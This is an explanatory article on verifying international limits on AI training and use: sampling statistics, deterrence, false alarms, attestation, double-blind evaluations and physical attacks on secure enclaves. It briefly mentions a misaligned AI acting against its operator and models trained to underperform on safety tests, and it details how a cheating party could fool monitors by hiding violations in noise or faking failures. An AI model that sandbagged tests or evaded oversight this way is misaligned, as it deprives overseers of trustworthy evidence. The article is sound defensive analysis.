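# Verifying AI training and use between parties who do not trust each other

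## What has to be checked, and what each side fears

AI verification is the set of methods one party uses to check that another keeps agreed rules on developing and using artificial intelligence. Its purpose comes from arms control, and most of its tools come from cryptography and computer security. Suppose two rival states agree that nobody on their territory may start a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations until the developer's current best model has passed an agreed set of safety tests. Each state must then check how machines are used in buildings that the other owns and guards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet gone through formal peer review, points out that finding a data centre is much easier than finding out what it does. It adds that examining the AI products on public sale would miss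 everything a state keeps to itself. The paper uses two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that runs the AI hardware and must show that it keeps the rules, and the verifier is the party that demands evidence and will not take the prover's word. In a treaty between equals, each state is the prover for its own hardware and the verifier for the other's.

No such agreement exists, but the two states that would matter most have begun to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on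 AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue. By 4 December, Beijing was warning of a "technological iron curtain" after new American limits on access to chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. A ceiling on training would require inspections, unlike an incident channel, where each side decides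 for itself what to tell the other. There is some demand for the means to enforce such a ceiling, as the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked in July 2026 for tools to pace development.

### What happens inside the data centre

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that combines them with an input. Running an input through the weights once is called a forward pass. In a language model, a forward pass predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

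Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, calculate which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and adjust all the weights slightly. A large run repeats this many thousands of times. A single chip would take too long, so thousands of chips share the work of each step and exchange partial results over cables. The operator occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not lose the whole run's progress. Serving the finished model to users, called inference, requires only forward passes. The model produces its answer token by token, and its weights do not change. The same chips can do both training and inference.

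A common estimate of the number of operations in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens of training text, if the model uses all its weights on every token. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens then takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a little over the limit in the example. If 30,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run lasts 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months.

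These figures are only illustrative, but verification is thought feasible because the scale is so large. Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Work of that size is an industrial undertaking, whereas policing smaller jobs could mean intruding on modest computing clusters and even consumer hardware. They concede that the restriction leaves out some possible dangers, since a frontier model might be dangerous even when its owner runs it on a small scale.

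### A threat from both sides

The verifier fears forged evidence. A state that wants to train a forbidden model could hand over the logs of a smaller one, or claim that its chips were only answering customers' questions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring system for existing data centres, assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and that its hackers are as good as any in the world. Under that assumption, the verifier can't rely on a company to confirm what its government says.

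The hardest case in the draft is a model that both sides have approved but that the prover secretly uses for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The weights and chips would be in order, and only the content of the work would break the rules. The draft argues that a system able to catch this could also catch secret training. That seems right for monitored work, but the system would not help with a data centre that has no monitors.

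A prover that wanted to cheat would gain little by switching the monitors off, because the verifier would notice that the reports had stopped. It would have to make the monitors keep producing plausible false reports. The draft admits that the prover has one advantage. It can build a replica of the whole installation, practise attacks on it in secret, and use only the ones that worked on the real installation.

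The prover fears theft. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model in the example takes up two terabytes, which fit on a single commercial drive. The training code, training data and customers' queries are stored nearby. In the draft's worst case, the verifier, like the prover, is a state working with its companies, and its monitoring equipment gives it a presence inside the building. It could get secrets out through the optical fibre that carries the legitimate reports, through unintended signals such as radio emissions or sound, or through inspectors and guards it has compromised. Relations between the US and China in 2026 give some grounds for this fear. In September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by harvesting their output, and China called the charge groundless, according to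 The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

These fears conflict because the information that would reassure the verifier is usually worth stealing. Baker and colleagues expect declarations of who owns which chips to be tolerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declarations of what the chips do are harder to accept because they contain the weights and algorithms themselves.

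*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target for each side. The verifier should be confident that any evasion is either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. The prover's site should be no less secure than it was before the monitors arrived. Neither target requires perfection, partly because the draft treats a cheating state as a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught.

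### What it means to trust a device

In computer security, trusting a component means depending on it, whether or not there is good reason to be confident in it. If a trusted component fails or works against its user, any security claim that depends on it fails too. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a particular claim to hold. Designers try to keep it small because attackers can target any part of it.

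A device is unilaterally trusted if one party relies on it and mutually trusted if both do. Suppose an American-made processor in a Chinese data centre fingerprints the traffic between AI chips. It is unilaterally trusted if only the United States relies on it, to report accurately. It becomes mutually trusted if China also relies on it to leak nothing, and China then has to worry about what the American manufacturer may have hidden inside. The usual remedy is to remove China's need to rely on the processor. For example, China can put its own equipment between the processor and the outside world and let only short messages in a fixed format through.

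*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that inspection can do very little to make both sides trust a foreign device. Even after inspection, it classes chips that process information as untrusted unless the relying party fabricated and assembled them at home, and software as untrusted unless the relying party wrote it at home or can check it by formal proof. Analogue parts are the exception, since both sides can examine them. This working assumption rests on the draft's own research and on conversations with security experts, and other designers are less strict. It has a large effect on design because it rules out any scheme in which both states rely on the same modern chip.

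In a zero-trust design between states, no party has to accept any component on the word of its maker or owner, though each party still trusts its own equipment. Companies use the same phrase for an office network policy under which a laptop gains no privileges from being plugged in at headquarters and users must prove who they are for each resource they want. A company with such a policy still relies on the manufacturer of its processors and the service that checks its passwords, but hostile states doubt suppliers of that kind.

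### Fixing a record without showing it

Cryptography can partly resolve the conflict between evidence and secrecy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is always 64 characters long with the widely used function SHA-256. The SHA-256 fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, or to reconstruct an unknown file from its fingerprint alone.

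Suppose a data centre logs the entry "run 12, step 4,000, 30,000 chips" on Monday. The prover keeps the entry and sends the verifier only its hash. On Friday the verifier asks for the entry, hashes what the prover provides, and compares the result with Monday's hash. If the prover has changed 30,000 to 20,000, the hashes will not match. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment.

If an entry is short, a verifier that knows its format could hash every plausible combination of run, step and chip count until one matched, and so learn its contents without permission. To prevent this, the prover attaches a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and discloses that number only when it discloses the entry.

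*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which devices on the data centre's cables produce signed hashes of the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The prover stores the traffic or keeps the means to reproduce it. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover must feed the matching records into a sealed facility whose only output is an answer in a format agreed beforehand. Confidential data never leaves the site, even encrypted.

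A commitment does not guarantee that a record is true. A prover can commit to a false record and later open the commitment without trouble, and if it logged nothing, there is no record to open.

### Four claims to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals, which they developed from an International Atomic Energy Agency framework. The prover first declares its large computing clusters and what it did with them, preferably by technical means that keep the content confidential. The verifier then has to establish four claims.

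| Subgoal | Claim to establish | How a prover could break the rule of the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The prover did the declared work as declared | It reports customer service on chips that were in fact training the forbidden model |
| 1.B | The declared work meets the rules | It reports the large run truthfully and hopes that nobody notices the missing tests |
| 2.A | The known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what the prover declared | It leaves some of the chips' working hours out of its reports and trains in those |
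| 2.B | The prover has no undeclared large clusters | It trains in a building, or across many scattered sites, unknown to the verifier |

If all four claims hold, no large-scale computing broke the rules, but the rules may be inadequate. Evidence that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train doesn't show that the model is safe, and Baker and colleagues expect any fixed ceiling to become less effective as chips and algorithms improve.

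Two estimates of how soon states could establish the four claims differ in optimism, though both concern systems that have yet to be built. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, from features built into chips to programmes for whistleblowers, and warn that states could probably circumvent the technical ones until research advances substantially. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that verifying AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for confidential calculations.

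A prover needs to defeat only one of the four checks. Suppose a scheme has a 95% chance of exposing a false declaration, 99% for a missing test, 80% for unreported use of known chips and 30% for a hidden data centre. A rational cheat would build the hidden data centre, and the scheme would catch it only about 30% of the time, regardless of spending on the other checks. The expense of a secret data centre may change that choice. But advanced chips already escape the controls on them. Gulf News reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed computers with his company's chips were being smuggled.

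A cheating party could also split a forbidden run so that each part stays under the limit. For example, it could do 6 × 10²⁵ operations in unreported hours on known chips and another 6 × 10²⁵ in a hidden building, for a total above the limit of 10²⁶. As a buffer, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. Each part of the run would then exceed its threshold, but the checks would have to detect violations half as large.

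## Random checks, deterrence and false alarms

A large AI data centre does more work in a day than any verifier could re-examine. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips would handle about 17 billion requests a day. The verifier would therefore check a random sample of the prover's records and rely on fear of exposure to deter the prover from falsifying the rest. Cryptographers have worked out the theory behind this, and the statistics are simple. It is much less clear what two rival states should do when a check fails and nobody knows why.

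### The covert adversary

Cryptographers who design joint computations for parties that distrust each other used to plan for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious adversary may break the rules in any way. Protection against semi-honest adversaries is efficient but weak, and protection against malicious ones was usually too slow for practical use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) described an adversary between these two, the covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught. They believed that many businesses and governments behave this way because they could not risk the embarrassment of exposure.

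Aumann and Lindell measure protection by a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat. The first version of their work, from 2007, gives an example in which one party prepares a scrambled program for the other to run. To show that the program is not rigged, the first party prepares ten scrambled copies. The second party picks nine at random, has them unscrambled for inspection, and runs the tenth. If one copy is rigged, the cheat succeeds only when that copy is the one left over. This happens one time in ten, so the deterrence factor is 9/10.

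*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* turns the idea into a rule for states that cheating loses on average when the chance of detection times the cost of exposure exceeds the expected gain. Aumann and Lindell expect a party to weigh the risk against the benefit, but the formal definition does not include this inequality. Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a state, and exposure would cost it $40 billion through lost trade and a rival no longer bound by the agreement. The state then loses on average by cheating if the chance of detection exceeds 10/40, or 25%. At 30% the expected cost is $12 billion and the state should refrain, but at 20% it is $8 billion, so the state still gains on average by cheating.

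This calculation assumes that the state keeps its gain even when caught, as it would if it already had the finished model. Aumann and Lindell also define a stronger form of security, in which a detected cheat gets nothing. They compare the weaker form to letting a bank robber keep the money after his arrest. If detection came early enough to stop the training run, the state would gain its $10 billion only when it escaped detection, and the threshold would fall from 25% to 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. The difference grows with the model's value. If the secret model were worth $100 billion, even certain exposure afterwards would not deter the state, because the penalty is only $40 billion. Detection in time to stop the run would still deter it at any probability above 100/140, or about 71%.

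Nobody can estimate the value of a strategic lead in AI this precisely, so the threshold in a real agreement would be a guess. The model is still useful to a designer because a covert adversary has to stay hidden on every attempt, while an open attacker can fail any number of times. Weak checks therefore add up, and two independent checks that each have a 30% chance of catching a violation have a 51% chance together. The rule also assumes that the cheater cares about the consequences of being caught. One reader of the draft objected that a misaligned AI model, acting against the wishes of a prover that follows the rules, may not care.

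### What a random sample can show

Suppose a share p of the prover's records is false, and the verifier picks one record at random. The check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p. If the verifier picks k records independently, all of them look clean with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.1% and k = 3,000, the chance that every check comes up clean is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier detects the cheating with about 95% probability. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of 96% for 3,200 checks. In general, 95% detection takes about 3/p checks.

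| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.001% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 9.5% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, for the same reason that an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. On the fleet of 200,000 chips, 3,000 checks a day would cover about one request in 5.7 million. With a sample this small, it is possible to use checks that take far more computing than the work they cover, such as cryptographic proofs.

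### How much hidden work would matter

A small percentage of a large fleet can still be a lot of computing. If each record represents the same amount of work, 0.1% of the records from a 200,000-chip fleet is equivalent to 200 chips running around the clock.

Whether 200 chips matter depends on the rule. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would do about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year and take 40 years to reach a training limit of 10²⁶. They matter more under a rule about how a finished model may be used. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip in a large cluster can produce 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 200 chips would produce about 35 billion tokens a day, enough for more than 300 million social media posts of 100 tokens each. A covert influence campaign would need only a small part of that.

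Violations on the scale Baker and colleagues consider are much easier to detect. In the example fleet, 2,000 chips would be 1%, and 300 checks would have a 95% chance of exposing them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, whose goals also include catching banned uses of approved models, asks its readers what scale of evasion would be consequential.

If the parties want to detect a set number of hidden chips rather than a set share, the number of checks depends on the size of the fleet. The verifier needs about 3,000 checks to detect 200 hidden chips among 200,000, but about 30,000 to detect 200 among two million, where they make up only 0.01% of the fleet. However, the chance of detection grows as the verifier repeats the checks. At 3,000 checks a day, a violation that affects 0.001% of records has a 3% chance of detection on the first day and about 95% after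 100 days. A training run that lasts months allows enough time for this, but a banned job that finishes in an afternoon does not.

### What the formula takes for granted

The prover must commit to its records before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could wait to see which records the verifier wanted and make only those accurate. The prover can commit by sending the verifier hashes of the records before the verifier chooses which ones to check.

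The prover must also be unable to predict or influence what is sampled. Baker and colleagues point out that if the verifier sampled while the chips were working, the prover could change what it ran in response to each selection. They also considered letting a record's own hash decide whether it enters the sample, but found that a prover might alter trivial details of a record until the hash suited it. A shared coin flip avoids both problems if it takes place after the prover has committed to its records. Cankaya and colleagues use one for another purpose, to overwrite spare fields in network traffic with numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can steer the result, because neither knew the other's number when it committed. Using this method for sampling would also reassure a prover who suspected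 the verifier of choosing records for the secrets in them.

Finally, the formula assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, 3,000 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one when 0.1% of records are false, and the verifier needs about 6,000 to restore a 95% chance. Extra checks make up for misses only if the misses are random. They will not help if the prover has found a kind of false record that always passes, perhaps by practising on a replica of the system.

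### When honest records fail

Aumann and Lindell require detection accuracy, meaning that the chance of accusing an honest party must be negligible. They consider this crucial because otherwise a party caught cheating could blame an anomaly in the protocol. In their example, a player who is supposed to toss a fair coin makes 1 come up twice as often as 0. A 1 on any particular toss doesn't prove cheating, since an honest player would get a 1 half the time.

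Checks on AI computing don't currently meet this requirement, because a mismatch may come from cheating or from a cosmic ray, small rounding differences between machines or a fault in the checking software. The guarantee that Aumann and Lindell prove therefore does not automatically apply.

Suppose the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and one honest record in 10,000 fails by mistake, which is the false-positive rate of a method that Cankaya and colleagues cite for checking language-model output. An honest prover will cause about one false alarm a day. Cheating on 0.1% of records adds ten true alarms a day, for a total of about eleven, which an honest prover would cause only about once in 100 million days. Cheating on 0.001% of records adds only one true alarm every ten days, so ten out of every eleven alarms are still false.

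The verifier can wait for the extra alarms to accumulate. Let n be the number of checks a day, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of false records. Over t days, an honest prover causes about nft alarms, with a typical random variation of √(nft). Cheating adds npt alarms. If the verifier draws conclusions only when this excess reaches three times the typical variation, it must wait until npt = 3√(nft), which takes t = 9f/(np²) days. The table applies this formula to the 200,000-chip fleet with 10,000 checks a day.

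| Share of false records | Equivalent in chips | Waiting time if 1 honest record in 10,000 fails | Waiting time if 1 in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | less than a day | 9 days |
| 0.01% | 20 | 9 days | 900 days |
| 0.001% | 2 | 900 days | about 250 years |

Without false alarms, the verifier would need only about 30 days, rather than two and a half years, to detect the 0.001% violation with 95% probability. At the lower error rate, though, only a handful of chips can stay hidden for long, which hardly matters for a limit on large training runs. The higher error rate is more worrying. The draft proposes that AI "inspector agents" judge whether a model's output shows a banned use, and several of its readers expected such agents to raise many false alarms. Nobody has measured their error rate in a treaty setting, so the 1 in 100 in the table is only an illustration.

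The calculation also assumes that both sides know the honest error rate exactly. If they know it only to within 10%, the verifier can't distinguish an excess of less than 10% from honest errors, however long it waits. In the example, the 0.001% violation adds exactly 10%. A prover that planned to cheat would therefore have a reason to appear error-prone during the trial period, so that the agreed baseline would be high enough to hide later violations. One reader of the draft described a similar strategy, in which the cheater keeps its violations small enough to be hidden by the noise and the verifier learns from false alarms to ignore anomalies.

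Doubt about the cause of an alarm also lowers the expected cost of cheating. Suppose the state that stood to gain $10 billion and lose $40 billion was certain to be detected, but could blame a malfunction and pay the penalty only one time in five. Its expected cost would be $8 billion, so cheating would pay again. Treating every mismatch as a violation would not solve this, because the draft warns that false positives would soon cause the agreement to collapse. It cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of escalation on ambiguous evidence.

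### From a mismatch to an accusation

Under the draft's rules, the prover fails outright if it can't produce a challenged record or if the record doesn't match its hash. If the record is intact but re-running the computation gives a different result, the parties investigate instead. Aumann and Lindell considered the excuse that a computer crashed in the middle of a protocol. They argued that honest parties can save each step to disk, and that it would be highly suspicious if a crash also destroyed the disk at the critical moment. A data centre that keeps several copies of its records would likewise have little excuse for losing a record.

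Measured error rates can rule out other excuses. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015, that found roughly one and thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. If each of 200,000 chips counted as one such device, the higher rate would produce about one error a week across the fleet, and a sample of one request in millions would almost never include it. A modern AI chip contains more than one memory device, and these figures leave out arithmetic errors by defective chips, so a treaty would need fresh measurements on the chips in use.

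Visible breakdowns are much more common. Meta recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. From this, Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day in a 200,000-chip cluster. They warn that a prover could fake failures as cover for hidden signals, and suggest screening the records for suspicious failure rates. They have not yet tested their design empirically.

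Repeating the check is an easy first response to a mismatch. If the checking equipment made a random error, the second result will match the record. If the error occurred in the original computation, or the checking software always misjudges records of that type, the mismatch will remain and someone will have to explain it.

The next step would be a focused investigation, which Baker and colleagues list among several responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could temporarily sample more heavily from the machines or staff under suspicion. This works well when cheating is concentrated, because if two chips do only hidden work, almost every further check on them will fail. If the prover spreads the same work over the whole fleet, only 0.001% of each machine's records will be false, and the investigation will probably find nothing. Training would be hard to spread this thinly because the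 chips must constantly exchange results, but separate requests to a finished model would not be hard to spread.

The parties could also agree in advance how many unexplained mismatches they will tolerate. The draft proposes a similar budget, without giving a figure, for faults that the verifier's own equipment might cause on purpose, since each fault can leak one bit of information. A budget for mismatches might trigger an investigation at 50 alarms in 30 days, when an honest prover would be expected to cause 30. An honest prover would reach 50 by chance about once in 1,900 such periods. But a cheater who knew the limit could add ten hits a month, equivalent to nearly seven hidden chips, and would reach it only about 7% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a state from building a large violation out of many ambiguous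 ones.

Their list also includes much harsher steps. A compliance test that normally gives only a yes or no result could release more detail, although even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm. More people could examine the prover's declarations, starting with the prover's own employees and going as far as the verifier reading its code, which would end confidentiality. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. These steps would help settle real doubts, but they would also give a dishonest verifier a reason to fake alarms. Baker and colleagues present them as options and do not say how many alarms should lead to which step. The draft does not cover what an investigation should involve, but it requires the procedure to end by attributing the mismatch to either error or malice.

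Arms control has working precedents for parts of this. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study by Krass that recommends a permanent consultative commission of experts to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by repeating a nuclear facility's physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. Inspectors can recount nuclear material because it is still there, but a computation leaves only records, so a second check of an AI data centre can be no better than the evidence the monitors originally captured.

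The verifier may also have to convince other states before it can impose a penalty. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, an honest party learns who cheated but cannot prove it to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) says that this gap prevents the use of covert-security protocols in many practical settings. Asharov and Orlandi had already proposed a remedy in *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012), where the party that detects cheating receives a certificate it can publish. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party, and publishing one does not reveal the accuser's private data. They argue that the fear of public humiliation would make even a small chance of detection an effective deterrent. In an AI agreement, however, the private data belong to the accused. A prover could blame the verifier's equipment, then refuse to show other states the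 record that would settle the matter, on the grounds that it contains trade secrets.

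## Chips that report on themselves

The two sides would have less to argue about if the evidence came from the chip that did the work rather than from the prover. Many server processors and AI chips can already provide such evidence through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the hardware and software in use and someone elsewhere checks the signature. Baker and colleagues list these built-in features as the first of their six layers of verification. They think these features could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other layer, and note that some versions are already common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity.

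### From a factory key to a signed report

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. Attestation relies on a private key that, ideally, nobody can read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on current server processors.

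The vendor first burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives its private key from them, and the vendor publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The firmware, the code closest to the hardware, hashes the core of the operating system, and the chain continues up to the application, such as a training program. This process, called measured boot, records what runs but blocks nothing. A related feature, secure boot, blocks any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that secure boot does not fully resist physical attacks.

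The verifier then sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine returns a signed report that contains all the hashes and this number, which prevents the prover from passing off an old report as new. The report also includes a public key that the protected software created at start-up, so the verifier can encrypt messages to that particular software rather than to any machine that can show a valid report.

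Finally, the verifier checks that the signature traces back to the vendor's certificate, that the random number is its own, and that every hash has the expected value. To work out the expected values, it needs the source code and a way to turn that code into the same file, bit for bit. Otherwise the hash shows only that some fixed program is running. The lowest layers, including the processor's microcode, are closed source, so everyone has to trust the vendor about them.

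If the operating system allows remote login, an administrator can change the program after a correct report has been sent, and the report's hashes will no longer match the running software. Trask and colleagues therefore require a stripped-down operating system without remote login, keyboard or screen.

### Keeping the machine's owner out

Confidential computing adds secrecy to attestation. The chip creates a temporary key when a protected area of the machine, called an enclave, starts up. It uses the key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The machine's owner can switch the enclave off but is not supposed to be able to look inside. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one.

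Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, to offer the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on the company's next generation of chips. The GPU starts in a confidential state, encryption covers its links to the processor and to other GPUs, and it releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Weights, prompts and answers therefore stay protected throughout. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure that the protection slows an H100 by less than 5%, but jobs that move a lot of data on and off the GPU slow down more.

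Large systems are harder to attest. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined a Blackwell server whose GPUs are connected through shared switches and can be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. A customer can check the processor and the state of the GPUs, but not the program that manages the switches or the routes it has set. A report on the 30,000-chip training run in the earlier example would have to combine evidence from thousands of these groups, and the verifier would still have to trust the owner about some of the connections.

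Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an enclave as a way to separate three roles. A cloud provider runs the chip, a processor vendor secures it, and a customer controls the data. This separation works well if the three parties have different interests. Under an AI agreement, the prover would usually both run the chip and own the data, and the vendor might answer to the prover's government.

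### Signing a training log or a test result

Attestation could make it harder for a prover to commit to a false record. Suppose attested software runs the training. After every 1,000 steps, it hashes the weights at the beginning and end of that stretch, the training code, and the batches of text. It adds the time and the number of chips, then signs the result with a key that exists only inside the enclave. A run of 100,000 steps would produce 100 of these statements, each starting from the weight hash that ended the previous one. Baker and colleagues call this kind of hardware-backed evidence workload certificates. The verifier would learn nothing about the weights, and the prover could not forge a log afterwards because it would not have the signing key.

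A certificate could also cover a safety test by stating the hash of the tested weights, the hash of the test questions and the score. To enforce the testing rule in the earlier example, the verifier could compare the hash of the tested weights with the last hash in the training certificates of the developer's current best model. A match would show that the developer tested that model rather than a safer substitute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests using a similar method to prove that automated tests took place at regular intervals during training. It also suggests hiding the questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to underperform on those tasks.

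These certificates could help show that declared work was done as declared and met the rules, but they can't reveal chips that don't issue them. Work can also be disguised on attested chips. Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem to determine what a program does, and where its model and data are, when the prover has deliberately obscured this information.

### Tests with secret models and secret questions

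OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an attested test in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that Anthropic and the institute each kept their own asset on their own servers. Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public language model, in place of its secret models, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. The two assets would be brought together in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, on a machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

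Each side also provided a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents, and a researcher could write the test code using only the mocks. Staff at both organisations reviewed and signed the code, while services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the enclave's attestation. The real assets then went to the enclave over encrypted channels, and GPT-2 processed the five rows. Only the researcher who had started the job received the results, and the enclave erased the remaining data and shut down.

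Neither organisation had to hand its asset to the other, though the researcher did see the model's whole architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real test. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfers and computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot was meant to examine this approval process, not how well attestation resists attack. Both assets were public, so neither side had anything to lose. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not achieved the central goal of protecting real secrets on both sides.

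A later test used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outside evaluators had examined Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. One evaluator, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts that no model had processed before. They came from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own prompts. According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

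Both sides in such a test may also have code to hide, which the other side then can't review. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that the hidden code may call only functions from an agreed list, all open source and unable to send data out of the enclave. Software would check this without showing the code to the other side. In the Gemini test, removing Google's proprietary functions was too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against a list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to reproduce its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

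Google therefore supplied the model, the cloud, some unread code and the check on all of them. The test protected AVERI well against carelessness, such as prompts ending up in training data, but AVERI still largely had to trust Google not to deceive it deliberately.

### What both sides have to believe

An attestation report is only as good as four beliefs about the chip and its surroundings.

| What must be true | What could happen if it is false |
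|---|---|
| The vendor is honest | The vendor certifies a key that is not in any chip, and whoever holds that key can sign any report |
| No key has leaked | Someone forges reports without the vendor's knowledge |
| The firmware and the attested software have no serious flaw | The owner breaks into the enclave while its report still looks correct |
| The owner cannot tamper with the machine physically | The owner reads or changes protected data, or extracts the key |

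The verifier can treat a report as evidence only if all four are true. The prover mainly needs an honest vendor and sound firmware, because a hidden function or a flaw could expose the prover's model weights.

Trask and colleagues argue in *Double Blind Evals* that breaking an enclave would require the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer to collude, and that even an operator who physically inspected the memory could not recover its contents. Three groups of results published in the autumn of 2025 contradict this for the products they cover, including Intel's TDX, which the Gemini test used.

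### The attacks on memory

All three attacks used a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven announced the cheapest, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported another, WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, in which some of the WireTap researchers extended the work to newer memory.

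| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on servers with the older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Nobody interferes with the signals between processor and memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Encrypted memory tells an onlooker nothing useful |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | The same assumption, which also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation |

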